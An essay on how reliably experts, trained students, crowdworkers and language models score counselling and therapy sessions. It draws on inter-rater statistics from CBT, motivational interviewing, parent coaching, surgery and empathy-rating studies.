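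Raters may find it harder to agree on generic skills than on CBT skills. The UCL scale for generic skills had the lowest agreement of the three, although the intervals overlap a good deal. This fits Young and Beck's early observation that "understanding" was one of the hardest CTRS items to agree on. A developer using the scores to train an AI system could drop the items on which experts disagree, but would then have no measure of those skills.

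### Why other studies report much higher agreement

An ICC of 0.42 is far below what most studies of therapist competence report. A meta-analysis of 20 such studies, covering 1,272 recordings, found a pooled ICC of 0.82. But the individual results ranged from 0.42 to 0.97, and about 90% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to how closely a new team of raters will agree.

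Reported inter-rater reliability for the CTRS alone varies almost as much. Goldberg and colleagues cite an ICC of 0.59 from early testing on ten recordings in 1986, and one of 0.84 from the Beck Community Initiative, which trains therapists in Philadelphia's public mental health services. Yet Wiltsey Stirman, Gutner and colleagues (2015), in *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications*, report an ICC of only 0.61 for the same programme's training consultants, on 15 sessions they all rated. The consultants still agreed on whether the therapist had reached the pass mark of 40 in 14 of the 15 sessions (93%).

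These numbers can all be correct, partly because some ICCs describe a single rater's score and others describe an average of several raters' scores. By the standard formula, the average score from Roth and colleagues' six raters would have an ICC of about 0.81 on the CTS-R, almost exactly the pooled figure from the meta-analysis. The studies in the meta-analysis used different forms of the ICC, so some of the high results may describe averages.

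The choice of sessions also matters. Goldberg and colleagues' recordings came from every stage of the programme, from before the first workshop to two years after the last consultation, and total scores ran from 2 to 62 out of 66. Sessions that vary this much are easy to tell apart. The table is based on their reported averages and spreads and on the assumption that the ICC of 0.84 holds for the whole set, which together imply a typical rating error of about 4.4 points. The other figures follow if the error is the same size at every stage and the scores are roughly normally distributed.

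| Sessions | Average score | Standard deviation | ICC for one rater | Two raters agree on pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stages | 31.0 | 11.1 | 0.84 | 87% |
| Before training | 19.9 | 7.0 | 0.60 | over 99% |
| Six-month follow-up | 38.8 | 8.9 | 0.75 | 77% |

The same raters, making errors of the same size, would have an ICC of 0.84 on all the sessions and 0.60 on the untrained therapists' sessions alone. The difference between the programme's two published figures, 0.84 and 0.61, therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its raters became more or less accurate.

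The table also shows why agreement on passing can be high when the ICC is low. Before training, the average therapist scored 20 points below the pass mark, so an error of four or five points almost never changed the result, and chance would produce almost the same agreement. At follow-up the average was close to 40, and almost one decision in four would depend on who did the rating. The consultants' 93% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 15 therapists were near the pass mark. A certifying body needs to know how often raters agree about such candidates.

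A similar contrast appears in medical training. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (Hallmen and André, 2026) describes four communication experts who had long rated medical students together. On the recordings that two of them scored, their ICC was between 0.77 and 0.85. On six recordings used to check their calibration, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.24, even though 94% of paired ratings were within one point on a five-point scale. The six sessions were so similar that even one-point differences lowered alpha sharply.

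### Whether training together explains the high figures

Raters who train together can agree very closely without agreeing with anyone outside their team. Roth and colleagues point to a depression trial published by Dimidjian and colleagues in 2006, which had three raters who were all highly expert in CBT. Two belonged to the research team and had an ICC of 0.94. Adding the third, an outsider, lowered it to 0.47. If both figures describe single raters, the outsider's agreement with each insider was only about 0.24. In an even worse case, reported by Jacobson and Gortner in 2000, the ICCs were between 0.01 and 0.08 when two outside experts were compared with each other and with an internal rater.

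On this evidence, much of the agreement between raters in some trials comes from local convention. Two colleagues who discuss enough recordings will come to agree on what counts as a 4 on guided discovery, but another pair elsewhere may adopt a different standard. The two certified teams in the Louisiana preschools may have differed in this way.

But training together does not guarantee agreement. Roth and colleagues' raters worked on the same course and met every year to compare CTS-R scores, yet their agreement was only 0.42. Perhaps meeting once a year is not enough. The Beck programme's consultants met monthly to rate and discuss a session. By the time of Goldberg and colleagues' study, the programme also had a supplementary rating guide and an entry test that required new raters to come within one point of the reference score on every item for five recordings in a row.

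The meta-analysis could not settle the question. Studies with trained raters did not have significantly higher ICCs than the others (p = 0.09), but the comparison was weak because few studies had used untrained raters. Whether the raters worked independently did not matter either, but in this literature "independent" often means only that two people scored a recording separately, possibly after months of agreeing on how to score.

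Anyone who reports that a replacement rater agrees with experts therefore needs to say which experts. A student or language model that learns from one team's scores may learn that team's conventions as well as how to judge therapy. Testing the student or model against experts from another organisation would show how much of each it had learned.

### How expert error limits a substitute

If two experts often disagree about a session, nobody can match both of them. A substitute's scores will therefore correlate imperfectly with an expert's even if the substitute makes no mistakes. Statisticians call this attenuation and describe it with a formula:

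observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first scores × reliability of the second scores)

The true correlation is the correlation the two sets of scores would have if neither contained random error. Researchers usually estimate reliability with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC).

Hallmen and André give an example from German teacher training, in which students practised conversations with parents. Four school counselling experts all rated the overall helpfulness of 24 conversations. The reliability of a single expert's rating was 0.53, and that of the four experts' average was 0.82. Each conversation also had a separate overall grade from one expert. The correlation between the experts' average and this grade was 0.57, which looks mediocre. Taking 0.53 as the reliability of the grade too, the most that error would allow is

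√(0.82 × 0.53) = 0.66

and the estimated true correlation is 0.57 / 0.66, or about 0.86. The two ratings seem to measure nearly the same thing, and most of the apparent disagreement is noise.

The corrected correlation of 0.86 is uncertain. With 24 conversations, the observed correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8, and the correction widens that range as well as raising the estimate. The 0.53 comes from the helpfulness ratings and may not be right for the overall grade. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two sets of scores are unrelated. But the overall grade came from one of the same four experts who contributed to the average, so an expert who favors cheerful students could have raised both scores for the same student, which would make 0.86 too high.

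A perfect substitute would make no errors and measure exactly what the experts are trying to measure, so its reliability and its true correlation with them would both be . By the formula, its observed correlation with an expert would then be the square root of that expert's reliability. Another equally reliable expert would have a lower observed correlation, because that expert's scores contain errors too.

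| Expert scores | Reliability of one expert | Expected correlation with another such expert | Expected correlation with a perfect substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTS-R, six tutors | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| German teacher training | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| CTRS, Beck consultants | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| CTRS, Beck programme, larger sample | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

A substitute whose scores correlate at 0.60 with those of one CTS-R tutor would therefore be close to the best possible, and would match her better than her colleagues usually did. If the raters were as reliable as those in the last row, a correlation of 0.60 would leave plenty of room for improvement. Readers can't tell which case applies to a study unless it reports how well the experts match one another on the same sessions, as well as how well the substitute matches them.

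Hallmen and André treat the square root as a rough reference point rather than a strict ceiling. This is reasonable because the formula accounts for random error, but experts also have consistent habits. A substitute trained on the scores of one expert who always marks down talkative therapists can learn to do the same, and its correlation with that expert may then exceed the limit. The correction can also make a substitute look better than it is. It raises the result more when the experts seem less reliable, so measuring their reliability on a handful of similar sessions can make a mediocre substitute look excellent.

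Averaging several experts' ratings gives a better standard for checking substitutes. Using six raters like the CTS-R tutors would raise the expected correlation for a perfect substitute from 0.65 to about 0.90. But having six people listen to a 50-minute recording takes five hours of rater time per session, so this would be practical only for a small reference set.

### Whether expert scores predict how clients fare

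Even the average of many experts' ratings might reliably measure something other than the quality of therapy. If experts recognise good therapy, patients of therapists they rate highly should improve more.

*Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) combined results from 62 studies in which experts or trained researchers had rated recorded or transcribed sessions. Competence had a small positive correlation with outcome (r = 0.17, based on 4,082 patients), which corresponds to about 3% of the variation in how patients fared. The correlation for adherence was 0.06 and not statistically significant. A 2010 meta-analysis had found correlations of 0.07 for competence and 0.02 for adherence, neither statistically significant.

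Most of these studies treated every patient as a separate case, although each therapist saw several patients. This can mislead, because a warm and persuasive therapist may get both good ratings and good results even if the rated techniques contribute little to those results. Seven studies used multilevel models, which account for patients sharing a therapist. In these, the correlation between competence and outcome was 0.03, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.21. With only 517 patients, these studies cannot rule out a correlation as large as 0.17, but they provide no support for one.

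Correlations were higher for ratings that combined adherence and competence, often with a check that the therapist was not doing some other therapy. The correlation was 0.15 in ordinary analyses (four samples) and 0.23 in multilevel ones (three samples). But these are few samples, and the studies defined the combined measure differently. The correlation also varied with the problem being treated. It was 0.34 for competence in treating anxiety disorders, but negative for substance use.

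The true link could be stronger than these figures for several reasons. Rater error weakens the measured link, by the same formula as before. If one expert's reliability is 0.42, correcting for that expert's error alone raises a correlation of 0.17 to 0.26. The same correction raises 0.03 only to 0.05, so rater error cannot explain why the multilevel result is so small. Many of the therapists were in clinical trials, which train and supervise their therapists closely. If nearly everyone is competent, differences in competence cannot explain much. Raters also heard only about a third of the sessions on average.

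The link between ratings and outcomes could also be weaker than it looks. A motivated patient with one straightforward problem gives the therapist more chances to show skill and is also more likely to recover, so the two would be correlated even if the therapist's skill made no difference. The relation may also not be linear. Power and colleagues mention a study of drug counselling in which patients did best when their counsellor followed the manual to a moderate degree, which is what one would expect from the argument from clinical judgement if good therapists know when to depart from the manual.

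These results do not favour any cheaper rater, since the meta-analysis did not compare experts with anyone else. But they do limit the sense in which expert scores are a "gold standard": the scores are the best available record of what practitioners of a method regard as good practice. A substitute that reproduces them has learned that view, but there is little evidence that it has also learned what helps patients.

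How much it matters whether expert scores predict recovery depends on what the scores are used for. Researchers who need to show that the therapists in a trial delivered CBT can use expert scores even if they don't predict recovery, because the researchers are checking which treatment patients received. A clinic that wants to hire the therapists whose patients will improve most has much less reason to rely on expert scores. It could look at patients' results directly, but it would need many patients per therapist and a way to adjust for some therapists taking on harder cases.

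## The case for students and other trained lay coders

Lay coders do not practise the profession but have learned to apply its scoring instrument. The case for using them is that if a manual describes what earns each score, a rater mainly needs to know the manual. A rater must also give the same kind of sentence the same code on the fortieth recording as on the first. That skill is different from the ability to treat clients, which a licence certifies, and a patient undergraduate may be better at it than a busy therapist.

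Lay coders may also be less loyal to a particular school of therapy. A therapist who has spent ten years in one school has firm views about what a good session sounds like, and may rate by those views instead of the form, as some of Young and Beck's early raters did. Students have fewer such views, but they usually learn an instrument from someone who believes in the method, and could easily pick up that person's preferences along with the definitions.

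Researchers already rely on lay coders more than the phrase "trained observers" suggests. Marino and colleagues checked family therapists' reports of their own sessions against those of ten observers, who were undergraduates and graduates with no experience of coding fidelity. The observers trained for two months, meeting twice a week.

Someone can know a treatment well and still rate it poorly. In *Assessing fidelity to family-based treatment*, an expert, the therapists, the parents and a peer rater scored sessions of a treatment for young people with eating disorders. Only the expert had training in rating. The therapists' average scores were close to the expert's, but on individual items they agreed with the expert much less than the peer did. The therapists were judging their own work, so self-interest may explain some of the disagreement.

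### Agreeing with one another and agreeing with an expert

Studies of lay coders usually report how well the coders agree with one another. Anyone replacing an expert also needs to know how well the coders agree with the expert, because a team whose members agree closely can still rate sessions very differently from the expert.

Suppose a trainer leads two students to think that empathy on the MITI means a warm manner. The students and an expert then score five invented sessions.

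| What happens in the session | Expert | Student 1 | Student 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brisk counsellor grasps even what the client only hints at | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| A counsellor with a flat voice understands nearly everything | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| A very warm counsellor follows the main points | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| A warm counsellor keeps guessing wrong | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| A cold counsellor hardly listens | 1 | 1 | 1 |

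The two students' scores correlate at 0.97 with each other but only at 0.20 and 0.09 with the expert's. Adding a third student with the same trainer would not expose the mistake the first two share, and averaging the scores would not remove it. A fixed correction would not help either, because the students' scores rank the sessions in the wrong order.

Moyers, Rowell and colleagues (2016) tested the reliability of the current version of the MITI in *The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Code (MITI 4)*. They trained four undergraduates with no professional background, had them score 50 recordings of real treatment sessions, and measured how well they agreed with one another. Agreement was good to excellent on every measure except the count of statements emphasising the client's autonomy and the percentage of reflections that were complex. The second exception matters in practice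 because the manual sets a threshold for that percentage. Reliability was also lower when fewer raters contributed, so a project with a single student coder should expect lower reliability than the study's main result. The study is good evidence that undergraduates can learn to use the MITI in the same way as one another, but much weaker evidence that they use it as an experienced trainer in motivational interviewing would.

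*A training outline for conducting psychotherapy process ratings* (2010) reports good to excellent agreement among doctoral students in clinical psychology after a structured course in rating therapists' techniques. These students were also training to join the profession, so their agreement is weaker evidence of how well people outside it would agree.

Some projects require only that coders agree with each other. In *ACTonFood*, a trial of group treatments for keeping weight off, two observers with bachelor's degrees trained for about eight hours under a senior psychologist, until they reached 80% agreement with each other on two sessions in a row. They then used a checklist of what each session was supposed to cover, and the team discarded data on which their agreement fell below 80%. A rule like this guarantees a respectable reliability figure, but it probably removes the sessions that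 were hardest to judge.

Testing both kinds of agreement takes more preparation. For *Clinical supervision approach predicts evidence-based trauma treatment delivery in children's mental health*, three expert coders first scored ten training files and settled their differences. Six research assistants with bachelor's degrees then scored ten files alone. They could start on the real recordings only when their overall ICC reached 0.80, and the team checked their agreement with the expert trainers and with one another. An assistant whose ICC on any single item was 0.60 or lower had to review and practice more. The assistants had also taken a two-day clinical course and a ten-hour online one, so they knew a good deal about the therapy by the time they passed.

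### Which codes lay coders get right

A master's thesis from the University of Tartu in Estonia, *MITI 4.2.1 hindamissüsteemi rakendatavus ja hindajatevaheline kooskõla simuleeritud tingimustes* (Saunoris, 2025), lets readers compare the two kinds of agreement code by code. Four trained coders and one expert scored the same 14 interviews. In each interview, a third-year medical student discussed a topic such as diet or exercise with someone playing a patient. Saunoris was one of the four coders and also played a patient.

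The reported ICCs among the coders, 0.73 to 0.97, are for the average of all four coders' scores. The middle column of the table shows these ICCs converted with the standard formula to the agreement expected between two single coders. This makes them roughly comparable to the last column, which gives the lowest and highest ICC between a single coder and the expert.

| MITI measure | One coder with another (estimated) | One coder with the expert |
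|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.83 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Simple reflections | 0.71 | 0.71 to 0.85 |
| Ratio of reflections to questions | 0.77 | 0.61 to 0.90 |
| Complex reflections | 0.41 | 0.22 to 0.59 |
| Giving information | 0.51 | 0.02 to 0.47 |
| Encouraging talk of change (global) | 0.57 | 0.43 to 0.76 |
| Not dwelling on reasons against change (global) | 0.50 | 0.22 to 0.50 |
| Partnership (global) | 0.68 | 0.32 to 0.55 |
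| Empathy (global) | 0.45 | 0.14 to 0.28 |

Having an expert score questions and simple reflections would add little. On both, the coders agreed well with one another and at least as well with the expert.

On complex reflections, the coders agreed about as poorly with one another as with the expert, which suggests that each drew the line between simple and complex in a slightly different place. More practice together might fix that. On partnership and empathy, they agreed noticeably better with one another than with the expert, as they would if they had settled on their own idea of these qualities. In that case, more practice together could worsen their agreement with the expert. Differences in strictness are not the main reason for the poor agreement with the expert on empathy, since the coders' correlations with the expert, which ignore strictness, were only 0.19 to 0.38.

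I would not put much weight on the exact numbers.

With only 14 interviews, the 95% interval for each coder's agreement with the expert on empathy includes 0.45, the coders' estimated agreement with one another. The coders may therefore have agreed with the expert at least as well as they agreed with each other. The study also used only one expert, and Roth and colleagues' six tutors show how much the choice of expert can matter.

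The code for giving information does not fit the idea that lay coders are good at counts and bad at global ratings. It is an ordinary count, yet one coder's agreement with the expert on it was close to zero. The MITI's tie-breaking rule may be partly responsible, because under it coders count doubtful cases of persuasion as giving information. A code's reliability also depends on the sessions being coded. Acts that go against motivational interviewing had the highest agreement of all in Tartu, but they were one of two measures on which Karolinska's coders were only "fair", according to *Correspondence between practitioners' self-assessment and independent motivational interviewing treatment integrity ratings*.

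A much larger comparison had results more favorable to lay coders. Expert raters and supervised novices scored 359 videos of students in role plays with people simulating depression, and the ICCs between novices and experts were 0.71 to 0.86. The scales included the Cognitive Therapy Scale, so the novices were judging competence as well as counting behaviors. Agreement between raters was highest on that scale (0.66 to 0.78) and lowest on empathy (0.39 to 0.67). Role plays are easier to rate than real sessions, though, because every student faces a similar patient and the rater hardly has to allow for how difficult the patient is.

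### Undergraduates who coached clinicians

Undergraduates at the University of Delaware scored sessions and then used the scores to coach the clinicians who had run them. *Effects and Processes of Fidelity-Focused Consultation* (Caron, 2017) describes this work on Attachment and Biobehavioral Catch-up (ABC), a programme for parents of infants and toddlers who have experienced early adversity. The clinician watches parent and child together and comments on what the parent does as it happens. For example, if a mother picks up her whimpering baby, the clinician might describe what she did and say why it helps him.

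The student coder takes 30 to 60 minutes to score a five-minute video clip. The coder first marks everything the parent does that is relevant to the programme, then records whether the clinician responded to each act or missed the opportunity. A clinician's comment counts as off target if it gives wrong information, praises something the programme does not aim to change, or is ill-timed, such as praise straight after the parent has done something harmful.

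Caron's first study used 1,217 sessions from seven clinicians in Hawaii, and a second coder scored 117 of those sessions. The second study had 27 clinicians and 69 double-coded sessions. The ICCs are for a single coder.

| Measure | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| On-target comments per minute | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Share of comments on target | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Share of opportunities missed | 0.76 | 0.72 |
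| Average amount of information per comment | 0.74 | 0.72 |

These figures again describe agreement within the laboratory that developed the measure. But in earlier work that Caron cites, the scores were also related to outcomes. Parents changed more when their clinician made more on-target comments and when a larger share of the clinician's comments were on target. Expert ratings of competence in psychotherapy have a weak record of predicting outcomes. The comparison somewhat favours ABC, because its outcome is the behaviour that the clinician comments on, while the outcome in psychotherapy is recovery from depression. A parent who is already responsive also gives the clinician more to comment on.

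The seven clinicians in Hawaii had master's degrees and an average of ten years in their fields. Each week they scored clips of their own sessions, and an undergraduate went over their comments and coding with them in a half-hour video call. A student might explain that a comment was off target because the clinician had spoken to the child instead of the parent. Although the clinicians knew far more about families, the students knew the instrument better and were the authority on what counted as a good comment.

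During the first five months of these calls, the clinicians' on-target comments roughly doubled, from about 0.7 to 1.4 per minute, and the share of their comments that were on target rose by about 18 percentage points. Neither measure changed significantly in the months before the calls began or in the second five months. The gains lasted up to 30 months after the calls ended.

The study had no control group, so the clinicians might have improved at that stage anyway. They were also getting weekly group consultation from someone with a PhD. Of the two measures, only the number of comments rose significantly faster than before the calls. The students who did the coaching also gave the scores during that period and may have hoped to see progress, although the scores did not fall once the coaching stopped.

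The reliability figures also cover only the summary scores for a clip. This matters for coaching because the students gave feedback on individual comments, where agreement may be lower, as it was for Lord and colleagues.

### Whether lay coders miss poor timing

The most common worry about lay coders is that they reward techniques they can recognize and overlook bad timing. For example, a client mentions for the first time that his father drank too, and the counsellor replies by asking how confident he is, from 0 to 10, that he can cut down. A lay coder can easily count the question as standard technique, but an experienced counsellor might consider it a mistake because it cut off a subject the client had just found the courage to raise.

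The Tartu results fit this worry. The coders did best on acts with an obvious form and worst on empathy, which Saunoris suggests demands more interpretation and a better sense of context. But low agreement on empathy doesn't directly measure missed timing, because the coders and the expert could have disagreed about tone of voice or about how much understanding deserves a 4.

ABC provides the best evidence for lay coders, because its coders had to judge timing. They agreed less about whether comments were on target than about how many on-target comments there were, which suggests that quality was harder to judge, but ICCs of 0.66 to 0.76 still show reasonable agreement. The students could judge timing because the manual specifies that a comment should follow something the parent has just done, and coders can see both on the clip.

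No manual specifies exactly when a CBT therapist should abandon the agenda for a bereaved patient, or which passing remark will turn out to reveal the patient's main fear. Lay coders are at a real disadvantage in judging such moments, but experts can misjudge them too. Only some of Roth and colleagues' raters noticed when a therapist had missed an important theme. The objection to lay coders therefore seems right for instruments that leave timing to the rater's judgment, but much weaker for instruments that define good timing.

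These comparisons all come from therapy and parent coaching, but the same distinction probably applies in other fields. A tutor who gives away the answer before the pupil has tried the problem makes a mistake that a manual can describe and a student coder can spot. If a mediator brings up money too early, the damage may not show until the talks break down two hours later, and a lay coder listening to a 20-minute segment would have little chance of catching it. For lessons, the Louisiana comparison is of limited help because it compared two groups of certified observers, not lay coders with experienced teachers.

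### Coding without supervision or after a break

Most of the good results come from lay coders who had support from someone more experienced. The ABC students met every week to review their coding. The sixteen undergraduates in *Capitalizing on natural language processing (NLP)*, who rated messages that coaches sent to users of an online CBT programme, met clinical supervisors weekly to resolve discrepancies. Doctoral students with at least three years of supervised CBT practice also checked their ratings regularly. The final scores are therefore partly the supervisors' work, and a project that uses lay coders without this supervision is unlikely to get the same quality. Less support may partly explain why the local observers' ratings in the Louisiana preschools matched the research team's so poorly.

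A long break is a separate risk, because a student who returns from a summer away has had no recent practice. Even Lord and colleagues' coders, who scored every week, applied the labels somewhat differently after a few months. Before starting on new sessions, the student could spend an afternoon rescoring a few that an expert has already scored, which would provide practice and test agreement with the expert.

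## The case for averaging many crowdworkers

Crowdworkers are people hired online for short tasks, usually through a marketplace such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Most know nothing about counselling and get only a few sentences of instruction, so one crowdworker's score for a session is unreliable. But if ten crowdworkers make mistakes independently, the mistakes largely cancel out in the average, and on a short task ten crowdworkers can be much cheaper and faster than one expert.

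### What averaging removes and what it leaves

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of several raters, if one rater has reliability r and there are k of them:

reliability of the average = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The standard Spearman-Brown formula converts an ICC of 0.42 for one CBT tutor to 0.81 for the average of six. For a crowdworker with a reliability of 0.30, averaging five workers gives 1.5 / 2.2 = 0.68, and averaging ten gives 3 / 3.7 = 0.81. The gains are small after that, with twenty more workers adding only 0.12.

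The formula assumes that the workers' errors are unrelated. Suppose instead that every worker scores half a point too high, and that each also makes a random error with a standard deviation of one point.

| Workers averaged | Reliability of the average | Typical distance from the correct score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.51 |

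With 100 workers, the reliability is nearly perfect, but the average is still half a point too high. No number of workers would bring the error below 0.5, because averaging cannot cancel a mistake that everyone makes in the same direction.

A shared error that varies from session to session is harder to remove than a constant half point, which can simply be subtracted. If crowdworkers mistake warmth for empathy, as the two students in the earlier example did, averaging more of them will only measure warmth more precisely. If the crowd's shared idea of empathy correlates at 0.50 with the experts' idea, and the expert scores contain no error, the attenuation formula gives a correlation with the experts' scores of 0.27 for one worker and 0.45 for the average of ten. Adding more workers could not raise the correlation above 0.50.

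The case for averaging many crowdworkers depends on how much of their error is independent and how much is shared. The balance seems to vary a great deal with the task.

### Short texts and single words

In *Coding Psychological Constructs in Text Using Mechanical Turk*, Tosti-Kharas and Conley (2016) found that crowdworkers' combined ratings agreed well with experts' ratings. For a total of $19, about ten workers scored each of 30 short accounts of events that had changed how people saw their careers. They rated several qualities, such as the account's emotional tone, how far the writer had resolved the matter, and whether the story moved from bad to good. Tosti-Kharas and Conley acted as the experts and scored a sample themselves. The ICCs between the workers' combined ratings and the experts' ranged from 0.76 for resolution to 0.95 for the move from bad to good.

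The workers also agreed with one another, with ICCs of 0.72 to 0.95. These figures probably describe the average of about ten workers. If so, a single worker's reliability was only about 0.20 for positive emotion and 0.66 for emotional tone, and averaging raised it to the reported levels. The payment rule may also have increased agreement. Workers read in the instructions that they would be paid only if their ratings came close to the other workers' average, which gave them a reason not to report unusual judgments.

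Moffit (2018), in *Fuzzier constructs in content analysis*, tested crowdworkers on a vaguer quality. They read what students said to themselves about an academic problem and rated how constructive it was. Six randomly chosen workers were about as reliable as three doctoral-level raters.

The accounts in both studies took a minute or two to read, so the workers didn't have to remember anything from half an hour earlier. They were also judging what a writer felt or thought, rather than whether a professional had responded well.

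Rating speech sounds is a still simpler task. In McAllister Byun, Halpin and Szeredi (2014), *Online crowdsourcing for efficient rating of speech*, crowdworkers and experienced listeners marked each "r" as correct or incorrect in recordings of 100 words from children who had trouble pronouncing the sound. According to Medical Xpress' *Crowdsourcing a valid option for gathering speech ratings* (2015), the crowd's majority vote matched that of 25 experienced listeners on 93 of the words. Collecting the crowd's ratings took 23 hours, compared with three months for the experienced listeners. A later trial, *Differential Effects of Visual-Acoustic Biofeedback Intervention for Residual Speech Errors*, cites the same work as showing that nine or more crowd listeners do as well as a panel of three experts.

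But people who grew up speaking English have a lifetime of practice in recognising a normal "r", even without formal training. Very few people have comparable experience of hearing good and bad cognitive therapy.

### Surgical video

Surgery is a better comparison because the rater must judge a professional's skill. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) reviewed 17 studies of crowds rating surgeons in *Crowdsourcing in health and medical research*. Sixteen of the studies favoured the crowd, but the reviewers graded this evidence as low quality. Many of the tasks were simple. In *Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skill*, for instance, 30 crowdworkers and three experts rated videos of 49 surgeons doing two robotic exercises in a practice laboratory.

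Results have been much worse on realistic operations. For *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy* (2023), Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues cut eight keyhole operations on the oesophagus into 64 clips of under ten minutes. At least 30 crowdworkers and two expert surgeons rated every clip on a general scale of surgical skill. The crowd finished in less than two days and the experts in 3.5 months, although the experts were also scoring the full operations on a more detailed instrument.

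The two groups gave the same average score, 14.34 out of 20, so the crowd was neither more lenient nor harsher than the experts. Yet the ICC between them was only 0.18. The experts' scores for individual clips ran from 7.5 to 19.5, and the crowd's from 12.8 to 15.6. Averaging 30 people's scores narrows the range somewhat because it evens out chance extremes, but it would have preserved real differences that the workers noticed. Apparently they noticed few. A crowd that gives every surgeon about the same score can match the experts' average and still be useless for telling surgeons apart.

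*Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* (Olsen, Konge and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar result with 149 unpaid volunteers. Each of 45 five-minute videos of simulated prostate surgery received between 22 and 45 ratings. The volunteers' scores separated novices from experienced surgeons on only one of three parts of the operation. The volunteers said they would trust the surgeon to operate on them for 49% of the novices' videos and 52% of the experienced surgeons'. With only five surgeons at each level, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, but the two expert raters did distinguish the novices from the experienced surgeons.

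Olsen and colleagues think earlier crowds did better because they watched basic exercises and compared people with very different levels of skill. Almost anyone can see a beginner dropping things, but the surgeons a training programme needs to assess are nearing the end of their training and make subtler mistakes.

High agreement among raters does not guarantee that their scores reflect skill. In *Evaluating the evaluators*, Laverty, Chesnut and colleagues (2025) sent 70 videos of real operations to C-SATS, a company that sells crowd-based scoring and told them its raters' reliability was above 0.9. On gallbladder removals, trainees averaged 20.21 and practising surgeons 20.25. The scores did correlate with how many such operations a surgeon had done (0.65), but not significantly among trainees.

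### Doctors admitting a mistake

The closest parallel to scoring counsellors comes from medical communication. In *Video-Based Communication Assessment of Physician Error Disclosure Skills by Crowdsourced Laypeople*, White, King and colleagues (2022) showed 20 junior doctors three short videos of an actor playing a patient who learns that her doctor overlooked signs of possible breast cancer a year earlier. The doctors recorded a reply to each video. Crowdworkers and eight patient advocates rated the replies on qualities such as honesty and understanding. The advocates had all experienced serious medical harm, either their own or a relative's.

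The crowd was more lenient, averaging 3.55 on a five-point scale against the advocates' 3.19. But the two groups' scores correlated at 0.82, so they largely agreed about which doctors had done well. A shared bias like this is easy to correct. The advocates had lived through such conversations but were not professional raters, so the study doesn't show how the crowd would compare with communication experts.

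The number of videos also limited reliability. White and colleagues estimate that reliability would reach 0.65 with eight crowdworkers and six videos, and 0.75 with 12 workers and nine videos. Based on their variance figures, even an unlimited crowd could reach only about 0.83 with three videos and 0.62 with one. A doctor who handles a patient's first question well may handle her anger badly, and having more people rate the first answer wouldn't show this.

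### Experts, crowds and models on the same conversations

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared all three kinds of rater on 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. The conversations came from four collections, 50 from each, and each collection has its own framework, or set of questions: Empathetic Dialogues has three, EPITOME three, Perceived Empathy nine and Lend an Ear six. These 21 questions, or components, range from whether the supporter gave practical advice to whether the other person would feel understood.

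The experts were three of the paper's authors: two senior communication professors and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. For three of the four collections, the crowd scores came from the original studies. The language models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the main results are for Gemini. Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, in which a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

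The median across the 21 components was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and the model, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but its component figures have a median of 0.33.) Crowdworkers also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 components. This looks like a bias that crowdworkers share, because random error would not raise the averages so consistently.

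| Component | Between experts | Experts and model | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Exploring experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Expressing warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Making the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Paraphrasing to show understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
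| Communicating an understanding of feelings | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Experts agreed most about things visible in the text, such as questions and advice, and least about whether a reply showed understanding. Raters of therapy show much the same pattern. The components that were easy or hard for the experts were mostly the same for the model (a correlation of 0.67 across components), but the correlation between experts and crowdworkers was only 0.17. Crowdworkers did best on warmth and were poor even at recognising practical advice.

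The crowd's errors about dismissal would matter most to a supervisor. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts judged dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter had validated the person's emotions or shown understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts considered this dismissive because it treats a particular trouble as everybody's. Of four crowdworkers, one agreed and the others saw validation, encouragement to say more, or understanding. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers give people credit for meaning well.

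The language model was hardly better on this component, at 0.17. In the paper's supplementary results, none of the three models scored above 0.14 on it with either of two kinds of prompt. Dismissive replies may have been rare, which tends to lower kappa, but agreement among the experts was 0.49 on the same conversations. Anyone using such a model to catch harmful replies would want to test it on that specific task.

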